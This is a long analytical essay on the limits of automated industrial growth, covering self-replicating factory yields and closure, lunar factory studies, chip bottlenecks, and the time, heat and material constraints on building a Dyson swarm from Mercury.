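Limited demand is a serious objection to forecasts of fast growth, since people may not want everything an automated economy could make. Binder points out that giving everyone alive the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that people would find new things to want. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that has to come from larger desires or from firms and states that keep building to stay ahead of each other. It could easily slow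 somewhere between three and eight doublings because people lose interest in having more, particularly once solar film starts to cover places they like.

Regulation could slow growth sooner. Binder expects no ban to hold everywhere, because any state or country that allowed the robots would quickly become much richer than its neighbours. This seems plausible for factories, which can move, but less convincing for land, mines and power lines, where local opponents often block projects today. Still, a few willing countries with large deserts might be enough for the first several doublings.

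In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed these debates and asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most unlikely to be decisive, but they still thought high confidence was unwarranted. Growth ten times faster than today's would double the economy every two or three years, which is close to Binder's figure once he allows for delays and consumption.

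All of this assumes that robots will become able to do all the physical work. Binder argues that such robots will follow soon after AI that can do every remote job, since that AI could also control a machine. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and to perform surgery, so crude hands can do skilled work when a capable mind controls them. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot that works round the clock pays for itself in six weeks. But a surgeon operating remotely has assistants in the room to change instruments and deal with anything unexpected, and a self-sufficient robot industry would need machines for that too. Growth would be held back far more if robots couldn't do some essential jobs than if they were just expensive. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's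 analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

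## Errors, wear and missing parts

The growth rates in the last section hold only if every new machine works and industry can make every part it needs. Real factories turn out some faulty machines, good machines wear out, and a few parts may have to come from outside. A self-copying industry can keep growing despite many of these problems, but past certain limits it stops growing.

### How many copies have to work

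Suppose a machine has time for *n* attempts at copying itself before it wears out, and a fraction *y* of the copies work. It leaves *ny* working copies on average, so the population grows only if

*ny* > 1

A machine that tries to copy itself ten times in its lifetime, with a 50 percent yield, leaves five working copies on average, and its descendants multiply. If the yield is 5 percent, it leaves an average of half a copy, and the machines eventually die out no matter how quickly they work.

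Yield also affects speed. If each attempt takes one period and machines spend their whole lives copying, the population eventually multiplies by a factor *λ* every period, where

1 = *y* (1/*λ* + 1/*λ*² + … + 1/*λⁿ*)

For machines that make ten attempts, this gives:

| Yield | Working copies per machine | Doubling time, in copying periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2 | 4.9 |
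| 12% | 1.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 | No growth |
| 5% | 0.5 | Halves every 6 periods |

Scrapping half of all copies therefore slows growth but does not stop it. If copying takes a year, the 48 doublings from a billion kilograms of machinery to roughly the mass of Mercury would take 83 years instead of 48. At a 12 percent yield, they would take almost a thousand years, about as long as at today's growth rate of 3.5 percent. At a 10 percent yield, they would never happen.

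Wear reduces *n*, the number of copies each machine attempts in its lifetime. If machines last half as long and make five attempts instead of ten, the doubling time at a 50 percent yield rises from 1.7 periods to 2.0. At a 12 percent yield, the same change leaves 0.6 working copies per machine, and the population dies out. Cheap, short-lived equipment can suit a fast-growing economy only if most of it works when it leaves the factory.

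### What the replicator can't make

Closure, the share of its own parts that a replicator can make, limits growth in a different way. A factory with 96 percent closure by mass must import the other 4 percent, so its imports grow as fast as it does. If it starts at 100 tons, it needs 4 tons of imports for its first doubling, about 4,100 tons for its eleventh and 4.2 million tons for its twenty-first.

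If the supplier can send only a fixed amount each year, the industry stops growing exponentially and instead adds the same amount of machinery every year. Each imported ton supports 25 tons of new machinery at 96 percent closure, or 100 tons at 99 percent. Even after growth stops, the industry needs imports to replace worn-out machines. At 96 percent closure, an industry of 100,000 tons whose machines last ten years has to replace 10,000 tons a year and import 400 of them.

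How much missing parts matter depends on the size of the project. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, which would take a 100-ton plant 6,000 years if it couldn't copy itself. If the plant could double every year, twelve years of copying and about eighteen months of production would be enough. At 96 percent closure, the copying would need some 16,000 tons of imports, compared with about 410,000 tons if everything came from Earth. That would be expensive but conceivable. For a project that uses up a planet, even 1 percent is far too much to import.

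Raising closure to 100 percent is hard because a machine that makes a missing part is itself made of parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981) ask how many new kinds of part a designer must add, on average, to make each kind already on the list. If the answer is *r*, a list of *N* kinds grows to

*N* / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or more it never ends. The world economy shows that a finite list exists, since people and their machines already make all the machines there are. But nobody knows whether the list could be short enough for a small factory on another world.

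### A factory for the Moon

The best-known attempt to design a self-replicating factory came from a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would grow into a large factory using only lunar materials and could also build duplicates of itself.

Freitas and Zachary describe a lunar factory that would replicate itself. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up more soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast and cut parts, and robots assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The finished seed factory would be 120 metres across and would make 100 tons of its own components in a working year.

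The team chose the seed's mass of a hundred tons and its replication time of one year rather than deriving them. A hundred tons was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and it fell between earlier estimates for partly self-copying lunar factories and a much heavier design for an interstellar probe. Freitas and Zachary call the year a "trial replication time". Their estimates of the seed's power needs run from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which suggests how rough the design was. The study is decent evidence that a self-copying factory breaks no known principle, but it gives very little support for the claim that one could double in a year.

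Its calculation of closure is more informative. For each element, Freitas and Zachary work out how much lunar soil the factory has to process per kilogram of finished machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The scarcest element determines how much soil is needed. A design that uses only 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, while one that uses the 84 elements of American industry needs 2,984 kilograms. To copy 100 tons of machinery in a year, the first would process half a ton of soil an hour and the second 34 tons.

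Any of the designs could reach 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, so most of the digging is for the last few percent. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to import 5 to 10 percent of the mass, as parts engineers call "vitamins", or to design the machines around common elements. According to *Lunar Demandite* (2022), the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens. Fluorine is a halogen, so the NASA factory would also have to recover nearly all of the fluorine-based acid it uses in processing.

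These percentages count only elements. A factory could have every element in a computer chip and still be unable to make the chip. *Are self replicating machines feasible* gives a stricter test, in which the factory must make all its components and every tool needed to make them.

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) thinks most proposals fail because of the missing parts. He writes that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 percent closure, the share of itself that a system can make. The study actually took that range from earlier work on space factories that didn't copy themselves, which if anything strengthens his case. He argues that the missing few percent are the hardest things to make: chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in another furnace. Nearly all electrical insulation is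 plastic, which depends on a petrochemical industry and on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years.

Readers of Marinko's article replied that some meteorites are 3 to 5 percent organic material, that glass can insulate wires at low voltage, and that many asteroids contain iron and nickel that are already metallic. These replies show that the raw materials exist, but Marinko had asked for a step-by-step process that turns asteroid rock into finished machine parts with nothing from Earth, and he knew of no study that had worked one out. Not every engineer shares his doubts. Ellery (2022) takes nearly the opposite view in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*.

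### Starting with less than a replicator

A group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed a way to avoid launching a complete seed. Their plan, in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), begins with 7.7 tons of equipment that can't copy itself, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth.

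The second generation of machines is worse than the first because the refinery can make only poor alloys at this stage, so each machine has to weigh 2.5 times as much to do the same job. Later generations improve, and the sixth makes everything it needs. With two years per generation, the cheaper version of the plan lands 12 tons in all and ends with 156 tons of machinery and 60 robots. The faster version lands 41 tons and ends with as much as 40,000 tons of machinery and 100,000 robots.

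Electronics make up about 5 percent of the mass of the first set of equipment, so a lunar industry that made everything else would have roughly 95 percent closure. Metzger and colleagues calculate that if closure stayed at that level, the mass of electronics launched from Earth would grow exponentially, and within a few decades even the bare chips would cost too much to send. In their plan, the lunar industry therefore makes 90 percent of its electronics in the third generation, then 95, 99 and finally 100 percent.

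Those percentages are targets that the group entered in a spreadsheet. The model includes material for clean laboratories but doesn't cover how robots would build a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced lithography machines on Earth weigh about 150 tons each, as much as the entire industry at the end of the cheaper plan. Metzger and colleagues would accept much cruder chips at first, which is sensible because a mining robot doesn't need the best ones.

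The timetable also depends on each printer making half a kilogram of parts an hour, several times what commercial printers managed when the paper was written. At the commercial speed, each generation could take up to ten years instead of two. The paper suggests using the printers to make moulds and then casting most parts, which should be much faster.

| Design | Equipment landed | Copying time | What still comes from Earth |
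|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study | 100 tons | 1 year, by assumption | Possibly 5 to 10 percent of mass |
| Solar power workshop | 37 tons | 90 days | Anything beyond the main equipment |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tons in total | 2 years per generation | Electronics at first, then nothing |

The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes the workshop in the middle row. Its machine shop would copy itself, a chemical plant and an electromagnetic launcher in three months. In that time the plant would produce 23 tons of aluminium, iron and silicon. This is less than the mass of the whole installation, so the copy would be incomplete, which makes a short copying time easier to achieve.

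### Would chips hold everything back?

An industry on Earth starts with a big advantage, because the world economy already makes all its own parts. But one essential part can still slow the growth of everything else if its production takes much longer to expand.

In 2026 a commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested to Binder that advanced chips might be that part, and that doubling their production every year with present technology could be difficult. Binder replied that chip-making needs only a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that industry could offset long lead times by building more capacity in advance.

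Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years from order to output. The economy is eight times as large by the time the plant opens, so builders must always order eight times as much capacity as they would if plants appeared instantly. If instant plants would take 1 percent of all investment, plants with a three-year delay would take about 8 percent. An economy that reinvests most of its output could bear that burden.

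The commenter doubted that any amount of money could expand such a complex industry so quickly. Perhaps chips would become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling. The worry is reasonable because delays in a supply chain add up. If the firms that make lithography machines need two years to expand before they can fill the orders, the total delay is five years, the multiplier is 32, and 1 percent of investment becomes 32 percent. Nobody will have placed those orders five years before the boom begins.

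According to another reply in the thread, extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns, might be hard to expand quickly, but factories for older kinds of chip should be much easier to multiply. Older chips do less computing for the same money and electricity. But Binder calculates that if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy would still double in just over two years, even at present working hours. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in these costs could slow growth severely.

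Binder also admits he hasn't studied chips in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. On present evidence, chips seem more likely to delay the start of rapid growth by some years than to prevent it. Small factories in space are worse off because they can't order from a thousand specialised suppliers.

### Protecting the blueprint

Errors could also accumulate through repeated copying, as they do when someone photocopies a photocopy. They could build up in the stored design or in the machines themselves, but the design is far easier to protect.

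In a 1956 paper, von Neumann studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. The basic method is to do everything three times and take a majority vote. If each of three components is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, at least two are wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. The device that counts the votes can also fail, so a single vote-counter would limit the reliability of the whole machine. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires and had many vote-counters restore the majority after each step. He proved that the whole machine can be as reliable as its designer likes, provided the individual parts fail less often than a certain threshold. But with parts that fail once in 200 operations, he needed bundles of more than ten thousand wires.

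Stored data needs far less redundancy than a working computer. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a full description of the lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. If each bit had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in each generation, a single stored copy would pick up about 272,000 errors per generation. With three copies and a majority vote on each bit, about one error per generation would get through. With seven copies, about one error would get through in roughly a hundred billion generations.

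Random errors in the blueprint are not a serious obstacle to self-copying, because a machine can carry several copies and correct them by majority vote. Even seven full copies would add little mass, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that all the data for a space probe, including its AI, need weigh no more than a few grams. Engineers use error-correcting codes to get the same protection with much less duplication. Voting doesn't help against a mistake that was in the design from the start, or against a fault that damages every copy in the same way.

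### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors in self-copying probes explain why nobody has found alien ones in the solar system. He works on ageing and takes the idea from cell biology.

Ribosomes make all of a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. A slightly faulty ribosome makes more mistakes, so the next generation may be faultier still. This can happen even if the cell's DNA is perfect. In its simplest form, the level of defects *d* changes from one generation to the next according to

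*d*(next) = *s* + *f* × *d*

where *s* is the rate of fresh errors and *f* measures how strongly old defects cause new ones. If *f* is less than 1, defects settle at *s*/(1 − *f*). With *s* at 1 percent and *f* at 0.5, for example, they settle at 2 percent. If *f* is more than 1, they grow until the system fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay on the safe side of this threshold.

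Kowald uses what he calls a toy model to show how a loss of quality in each generation can stop self-copying probes from spreading. Each new probe works 5 percent less well than its parent and takes longer to copy itself. A probe that has fallen to 10 percent of the original standard can't copy itself at all. The stars are 5 light years apart, and the probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. After 45 generations they can no longer copy themselves, and they have spread no further than 225 light years.

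The model assumes the deterioration it illustrates, because it includes no repair or inspection. The probes therefore fail eventually at any rate of loss, however small. Kowald grants that engineers could build probes that stay above the threshold, but says nobody would want to. In Kowald's view, accurate copying takes more time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars to a probe that still works after a hundred generations.

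This is a plausible guess about some builders, but his conclusion requires it to hold for every civilization in the galaxy. It also assumes that a probe without runaway errors costs noticeably more, and whether it does depends on how hard it is to keep *f* below 1.

The history of machine tools suggests that it isn't very hard to make something more accurate than the tool used to make it. In the nineteenth century, engineers made flat metal plates by rubbing three of them together in pairs and scraping off the high spots, and all three ended up flatter than any had been at the start. Toolmakers used rough lathes to build better ones because they checked the product against a standard, such as flatness or a measured length, instead of just copying the tool. A replicator with an intact blueprint can do the same. Von Neumann's imaginary machine on the lake already had a similar step. Freitas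 and Gilbreath describe it as identifying each part it picks up and throwing back any that the instructions don't call for.

Even Kowald's rate of loss would not stop an industry that stayed in one solar system. If old machines keep working alongside new ones and all copy at the same pace, the average machine after 48 doublings is only 24 copies removed from the original. With a 5 percent loss per copy, it would work 29 percent as well as the original. By Kowald's formula, it could still copy itself, but would take more than four times as long.

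### Testing and scrapping

Error-correcting codes can't fix a cracked bearing, so a factory has to find faulty parts and throw them away. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts, all of which must work, and 1 percent of parts come out faulty. If nobody tests the parts, practically no machine will work. If a test catches all but one in 10,000 of the faulty parts, 99 percent of the machines will contain no faulty part, and the factory will need to make only about 1 percent more parts.

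Kowald is right that testing takes time and equipment. The test equipment also counts towards closure, since a replicator that imports its measuring instruments isn't complete. But a yield of 50 percent is enough for fast growth, and ordinary inspection can achieve a much higher yield.

Testing is harder for machines that place atoms. The researchers in Ottawa succeeded in 93 percent of their attempts to place a pair of carbon atoms. Without correction, a machine that took 32 such steps would get them all right less than 10 percent of the time, so a replicator that gets ten attempts would average less than one working copy. Drexler's target of one error in a trillion operations would allow about two trillion steps at that success rate. Placing one carbon atom per step, the machine could build only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, something like the mass of a hundred bacteria. Any larger replicator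 would have to tolerate some misplaced atoms or discard faulty pieces along the way.

The factory in *Nanosystems* could in principle discard faulty parts fairly easily, because it builds small blocks first and then joins them. A diamond block a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 180 billion atoms, so at Drexler's error rate about one block in six would have an atom out of place. Discarding these blocks would add only a fifth to the work. Finding them would be harder, since checking every atom might take as long as placing it. The factory would probably have to test whether each block works, and use designs in which a few wrong atoms make no difference.

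## Building a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm is a set of many separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960, and many readers pictured a solid shell around the Sun. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) reports that Dyson soon clarified that a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and proposed many small objects instead.

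The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times the power the world uses. Smith calculates that perfect collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could match present consumption with an area of only 13,500 square kilometres, about the size of Montenegro. People who want most of the Sun's output usually have much larger plans, such as running enormous computers or launching probes to other galaxies.

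Building a full Dyson swarm would mostly require factories that run without people and a way to get rid of heat, rather than the best factories imaginable, even though the swarm would use up an entire planet or a good part of the asteroid belt.

### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known estimate of the construction time comes from the 2013 preprint of *Eternity in six hours*. (The published article cuts the calculation down to a paragraph.) Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart and placing the collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Mercury is rich in metal, has weak gravity and gets about seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth. They make five assumptions:

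1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as usable energy, after all losses in conversion and in beaming it back to Mercury.
2. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material, for example with electromagnetic guns. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is simply lost.
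4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in the right orbits takes five years.
5. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be mirrors of much thinner film, supported by stiff struts, that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

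These figures are enough to work out how fast the swarm would grow. Each square kilometre of collector receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight, delivers 3 and uses 0.3 for launches. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so 0.3 gigawatts can launch a little over a million tonnes a year. Half of that mass becomes about 135 square kilometres of new collectors. Each collector therefore takes less than three days to power the launch of enough material for another of the same size, though the new one doesn't arrive for five years.

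In their simulation, the available power rises in five-year steps that gradually merge into smooth exponential growth. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and says a swarm made from Mercury could be complete "in a matter of decades".

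### What the calculation needs

None of the five assumptions requires placing atoms precisely. The collectors are metal film, struts and heat engines, and the energy available to make them is ample even by present standards. For every 9 megajoules used to launch a kilogram of rock, 81 are left for everything else. Only half of the rock becomes collectors, so 162 megajoules are available per kilogram of finished collector, about twice what industry now uses to make a kilogram of aluminium.

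*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023) gives a theoretical efficiency limit of about 95 percent for a swarm at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. Raising the collectors' efficiency from a third to 95 percent would nearly triple the finished swarm's power but shorten construction by only about six years.

The plan needs full automation. Armstrong and Sandberg find it plausible that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, with a factory in orbit that turned the material into collectors. It would be very expensive, but they see no fundamental technological barrier. Their calculation is for a fully automated version of that mine, which multiplies itself about 40 million billion times.

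The weakest part of the 31-year estimate is that it includes energy and collectors but leaves out the mines, launchers, smelters and robots, which have to multiply just as fast. In the project's last four years, this machinery would have to move several hundred million times as much material each year as the world economy now extracts. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, so if the machinery can double only once a year, the project takes at least 55 years, however much energy is available.

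### Slower factories

The five-year processing time can also be changed to see how much it matters. Suppose each square kilometre pays for 135 more every year, and these enter service after a delay of *T* years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = 135 e^(−*gT*)

This has the same form as the equation for an economy with construction delays. With a five-year delay, it gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year, so the swarm doubles about every eight months. Growth is this fast because, during the five years it takes to make one new collector, each existing collector collects enough energy to make hundreds more.

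| Processing time | Doubling time, half usable | Half of material usable | 5 percent usable | 0.5 percent usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 40 years | 60 years | 110 years |
| 50 years | 5 years | 280 years | 370 years | 550 years |
| 500 years | 39 years | 2,100 years | 2,600 years | 3,400 years |

The last three columns give the time until Mercury is used up. Waiting for the first batch of collectors adds another 5 or 6 percent in the column for half the material. The first entry is 40 years instead of 31, partly because the simulation ends when the last material leaves Mercury, up to five years before the last collectors are in place. Mercury's gravity also weakens as the planet shrinks, so later launches take less energy.

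Even with a processing time of 500 years between starting a collector and putting it into service, the swarm would be complete in about 2,100 years. Completing it within a human lifetime would require a processing time of about ten years or less.

A lower yield of usable material slows construction less. If only 0.5 percent of Mercury is usable, a hundredth of what Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the work takes about three times as long with a five-year delay and less than twice as long with a 500-year delay. A lower yield also makes the finished swarm smaller. With collectors as heavy as theirs, 5 percent of Mercury would cover a tenth of the sphere, and 0.5 percent would cover a hundredth. Covering a hundredth would still deliver about 70 billion times as much power as the world now uses.

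A yield below 50 percent is likely at the start. Smith lists Mercury's surface as only about 1 percent iron and 17 percent aluminium and magnesium combined. Most of the planet's iron is in its core, so early collectors would have to use the lighter metals, or silicon, which is nearly 30 percent of the crust. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that more material would go to waste at first.

### Melting the building site

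Heat is a more serious problem than slow manufacturing. Late in the project, the swarm would send about 10²⁴ watts to Mercury. If all of that became heat, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 kelvin to radiate it away. That is nearly four times the temperature of the Sun's surface and far more than enough to vaporize the mines and launchers.

Online critics of the preprint first objected to the way the energy would get there. Mirrors and lenses can't make sunlight brighter than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, someone could use the Sun to heat an object hotter than the Sun, run an engine on the difference and get free work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Since the Sun is 285 times as wide as Mercury, mirrors alone could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts. (One critic put the limit near 10¹⁵ watts by taking the Sun to be half a million times as wide as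 Mercury.)

Sandberg replied that the plan doesn't depend on focusing sunlight on Mercury. The collectors would first turn the light into electricity, then send the energy to Mercury as microwaves. This answers the objection because each conversion loses some energy as heat far from Mercury, and the second law of thermodynamics allows the rest to go anywhere. Laboratories already use ordinary electric power to make plasmas hotter than the Sun.

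But the reply doesn't remove the heat that the equipment on Mercury would produce. Sandberg accepts that getting rid of it isn't trivial and could slow down work that is too concentrated in one place. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, works out how much. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* can radiate at most

*P* = *σAT*⁴

where *σ* is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The materials that make up Mercury mostly melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and the best heat-resistant compounds melt near 4,000. If the equipment has to stay below one of these temperatures, there is a limit to how much power it can use.

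Overcoming Mercury's gravity to disperse all of its material takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The post assumes that an equal amount of energy turns into heat on the surface, and finds delays of decades to millennia, depending on the temperature limit. The table extends the calculation to other levels of waste.

| Share of energy lost as heat on Mercury | Surface at 1,000 kelvin | Surface at 2,000 kelvin |
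|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 120,000 years | 7,600 years |
| 50 percent | 13,000 years | 840 years |
| 10 percent | 1,500 years | 90 years |
| 1 percent | 140 years | 9 years |

The first row applies if a tenth of the energy goes into launches, as in the preprint, and the rest becomes heat on the surface. Machinery at 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to glow red, would then need over 100,000 years to dismantle Mercury instead of 31. The planet would also lose surface area as it shrank, which lengthens each time by about two-thirds.

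Efficiency therefore matters far more than precision. Cutting the loss from 90 percent to 1 percent makes the work almost 900 times faster, because waste heat per kilogram falls by that factor. Precision might even make things worse, since Freitas and Merkle's assembler would give off about 56 megajoules for each kilogram of diamond it built. That is six times the energy of a launch from Mercury, so a factory like that would have to be somewhere other than the surface.

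The heat limit also takes effect late. At 1,000 kelvin and 90 percent losses, the swarm would grow exponentially for a little over two decades, by which time it would be delivering around 250,000 times as much power as the world uses today. After that, it would grow at a constant rate of about 0.5 percent of a full swarm every thousand years. The limit therefore matters for forecasts that require most of the Sun's output within a century, but not for those that require only a vastly richer civilisation.

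### Moving the heat elsewhere

The most direct solution is to do only the mining and launching on Mercury. The small mine that Armstrong and Sandberg start with already sends its material to a factory in orbit, where radiators spread over a huge volume can shed the waste heat. The only waste heat released on the planet would then come from digging, launching and receiving power.

Those losses are still hard to reduce to 1 percent. Superconducting coil guns could approach perfect efficiency in theory, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume only 50 percent for similar guns that would launch probes, an efficiency that would put Mercury in the 13,000-year row. Current microwave receivers lose at least about a tenth of what they collect. According to the blog post, the receivers would probably be the hottest part of the system, and probably no material could stay solid at such temperatures and still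 convert energy well.

Storing the heat inside the planet would not help much. Warming all of Mercury by 1,000 degrees would absorb only about 1 percent of the worst-case waste heat. Heat also moves through rock so slowly that in ten years it would penetrate only about 25 metres.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests a more promising method, which it calls a sky scoop. A launcher throws rock only a few hundred metres up, and a heavy metal cup in orbit catches it as it passes. The collision turns about half of the energy into heat, but the cup carries this heat away and radiates it into space. Nobody has worked out how large a cup would have to be to survive the impact, or how soon it could make another pass.

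Asteroids would be easier to take apart than Mercury. Their gravity is weaker, so launching material takes much less energy, about 0.13 megajoules per kilogram from Ceres, the largest asteroid, compared with 9 from Mercury. Material spread over thousands of small bodies also has far more surface for its mass. However, the asteroid belt gets only about a fiftieth as much sunlight per square metre as Mercury, so the first machines would grow more slowly or would need power from collectors nearer the Sun. The belt also has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, so it could supply a full swarm only if the collectors were light.

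### How light can a collector be?

Estimates of a swarm's total mass can differ by a factor of about ten million. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) compares the traditional version, which has about the mass of Jupiter, with a minimum of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms at Earth's distance from the Sun.

The minimum comes from the pressure of sunlight, which pushes a collector outward while gravity pulls it in. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the balance between them depends only on the collector's mass per square metre. For a surface that absorbs all the light, the forces are equal at

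*L* / (4π*GcM*) ≈ 0.8 grams per square metre

where *L* is the Sun's power output, *M* its mass, *G* the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) warns that collectors near or below this figure must find a way to handle the push or they will blow away. Mirrors feel twice the push because they send the light back, so for them the balance is at 1.53 grams.

Practical designs are heavier. *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026), by Project Dyson, a volunteer group that plans such a swarm, puts the mass of the group's collectors at 13 to 85 grams per square metre. The next table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's location and 50 percent yield. It also assumes the worst case for heat, in which the surface stays at 1,000 kelvin and 90 percent of the energy is lost at the surface.

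| Collector mass per square metre | Share of Mercury mined | Time limited by heat |
|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kilograms | All | 120,000 years |
| 85 grams | 2 percent | 4,300 years |
| 13 grams | 0.3 percent | 670 years |
| 0.8 grams | 0.02 percent | 40 years |

Sandberg now prefers foil collectors held up by the pressure of sunlight, which would require material from only the largest asteroids rather than Mercury. Half the asteroid belt's mass would be enough for a full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun if the collectors weighed no more than 28 grams per square metre.

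Precise manufacturing might produce collectors that are thin, strong and efficient at the same time, but a swarm doesn't clearly require it. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) cites a 1979 estimate by Drexler that an aluminium film stays reflective at a thickness of 15 nanometres. Such a film weighs about 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves plenty of mass for supports and wiring. Manufacturers already coat plastic with thin aluminium without controlling single atoms. Complete solar cells are heavier, but *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) lists a commercial module that weighs 350 grams per square metre, one eleventh as much as the collectors in the Mercury calculation. At $25,000 per square metre, it is much too expensive.

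Foil that hovers is harder to control than foil in orbit. McInnes shows that reflectors hanging motionless above a star are generally unstable, so they would need constant steering. He finds an exception in a dense cloud, where the inner reflectors dim the light that reaches the outer ones, so the push of sunlight weakens with distance faster than gravity does. A reflector that drifts outward then falls back, and one that drifts inward is pushed back out. This holds for small disturbances in a simplified, uniform cloud, and the outer reflectors must be lighter than the inner ones to hover.

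### Keeping it working

A finished swarm would need replacement collectors for as long as it was in use. Project Dyson plans for operating periods of 10 to 25 years. If collectors last 25 years, the heavy swarm in the Mercury calculation would need replacements totaling about seven times the mass of Ceres each year.

A collector gathers enough energy to make its replacement in under three days, so renewing the whole swarm every 25 years would take only about 0.03 percent of its output. Material would be harder to find, because Mercury would be gone and the metal for new collectors would have to come from old ones. If each round of recycling lost 1 percent of the metal, half of the swarm would disappear in about 1,700 years unless new material was added.

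Slow factories would cause lasting trouble here, as well as delaying the start. Suppose recycling a collector takes as long as making one did. If collectors last *L* years and processing takes *T* years, the share of material in service at any time is

*L* / (*L* + *T*)

If collectors lasted 25 years, 83 percent of the material would be in service with a five-year process, a third with a 50-year process and less than 5 percent with a 500-year process. The rest would be in factories. A civilisation with slow factories could compensate by making collectors that last longer, or that are light enough to leave material to spare.

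Upkeep also has to prevent collisions. Armstrong and Sandberg treat these as a minor difficulty because collectors have plenty of energy for small course corrections. That is reasonable while the steering works, but Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, studied what happens after the steering stops.

Two collectors in crossing orbits can meet at tens of kilometres per second. A crash at that speed destroys both and scatters fragments, each of which may be able to destroy another collector. In a swarm with random orbits, the average wait before a given collector is hit is roughly

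orbital period / (2π*F*)

where *F* is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, the wait is two months. The whole swarm breaks up even sooner, in about two days, because debris from the first crashes multiplies so fast.

Project Dyson gives a much longer time, 41,000 years, for an uncontrolled swarm at that distance. In Lacki's paper, this figure applies to a sparse set of 340 objects, each as wide as Earth, that someone might use to signal to other stars, not to a swarm that collects most of a star's light.

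Builders would avoid random orbits and could sort the collectors into orderly belts, but the belts would drift once nobody corrected them. Over about 150,000 years, Jupiter's gravity can stretch steeply tilted orbits at Earth's distance until they cross others. A dense swarm might have millions of belts, so much smaller shifts could be enough to start collisions. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, adds that belts don't delay collisions once orbits begin to cross. They reduce the speed at which collectors meet but also crowd them into less space, and the two effects cancel.

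The Sun slowly brightens as it ages, which upsets the balance between light and gravity that keeps hovering foil in place. Lacki estimates that without adjustment, the foil would drift out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

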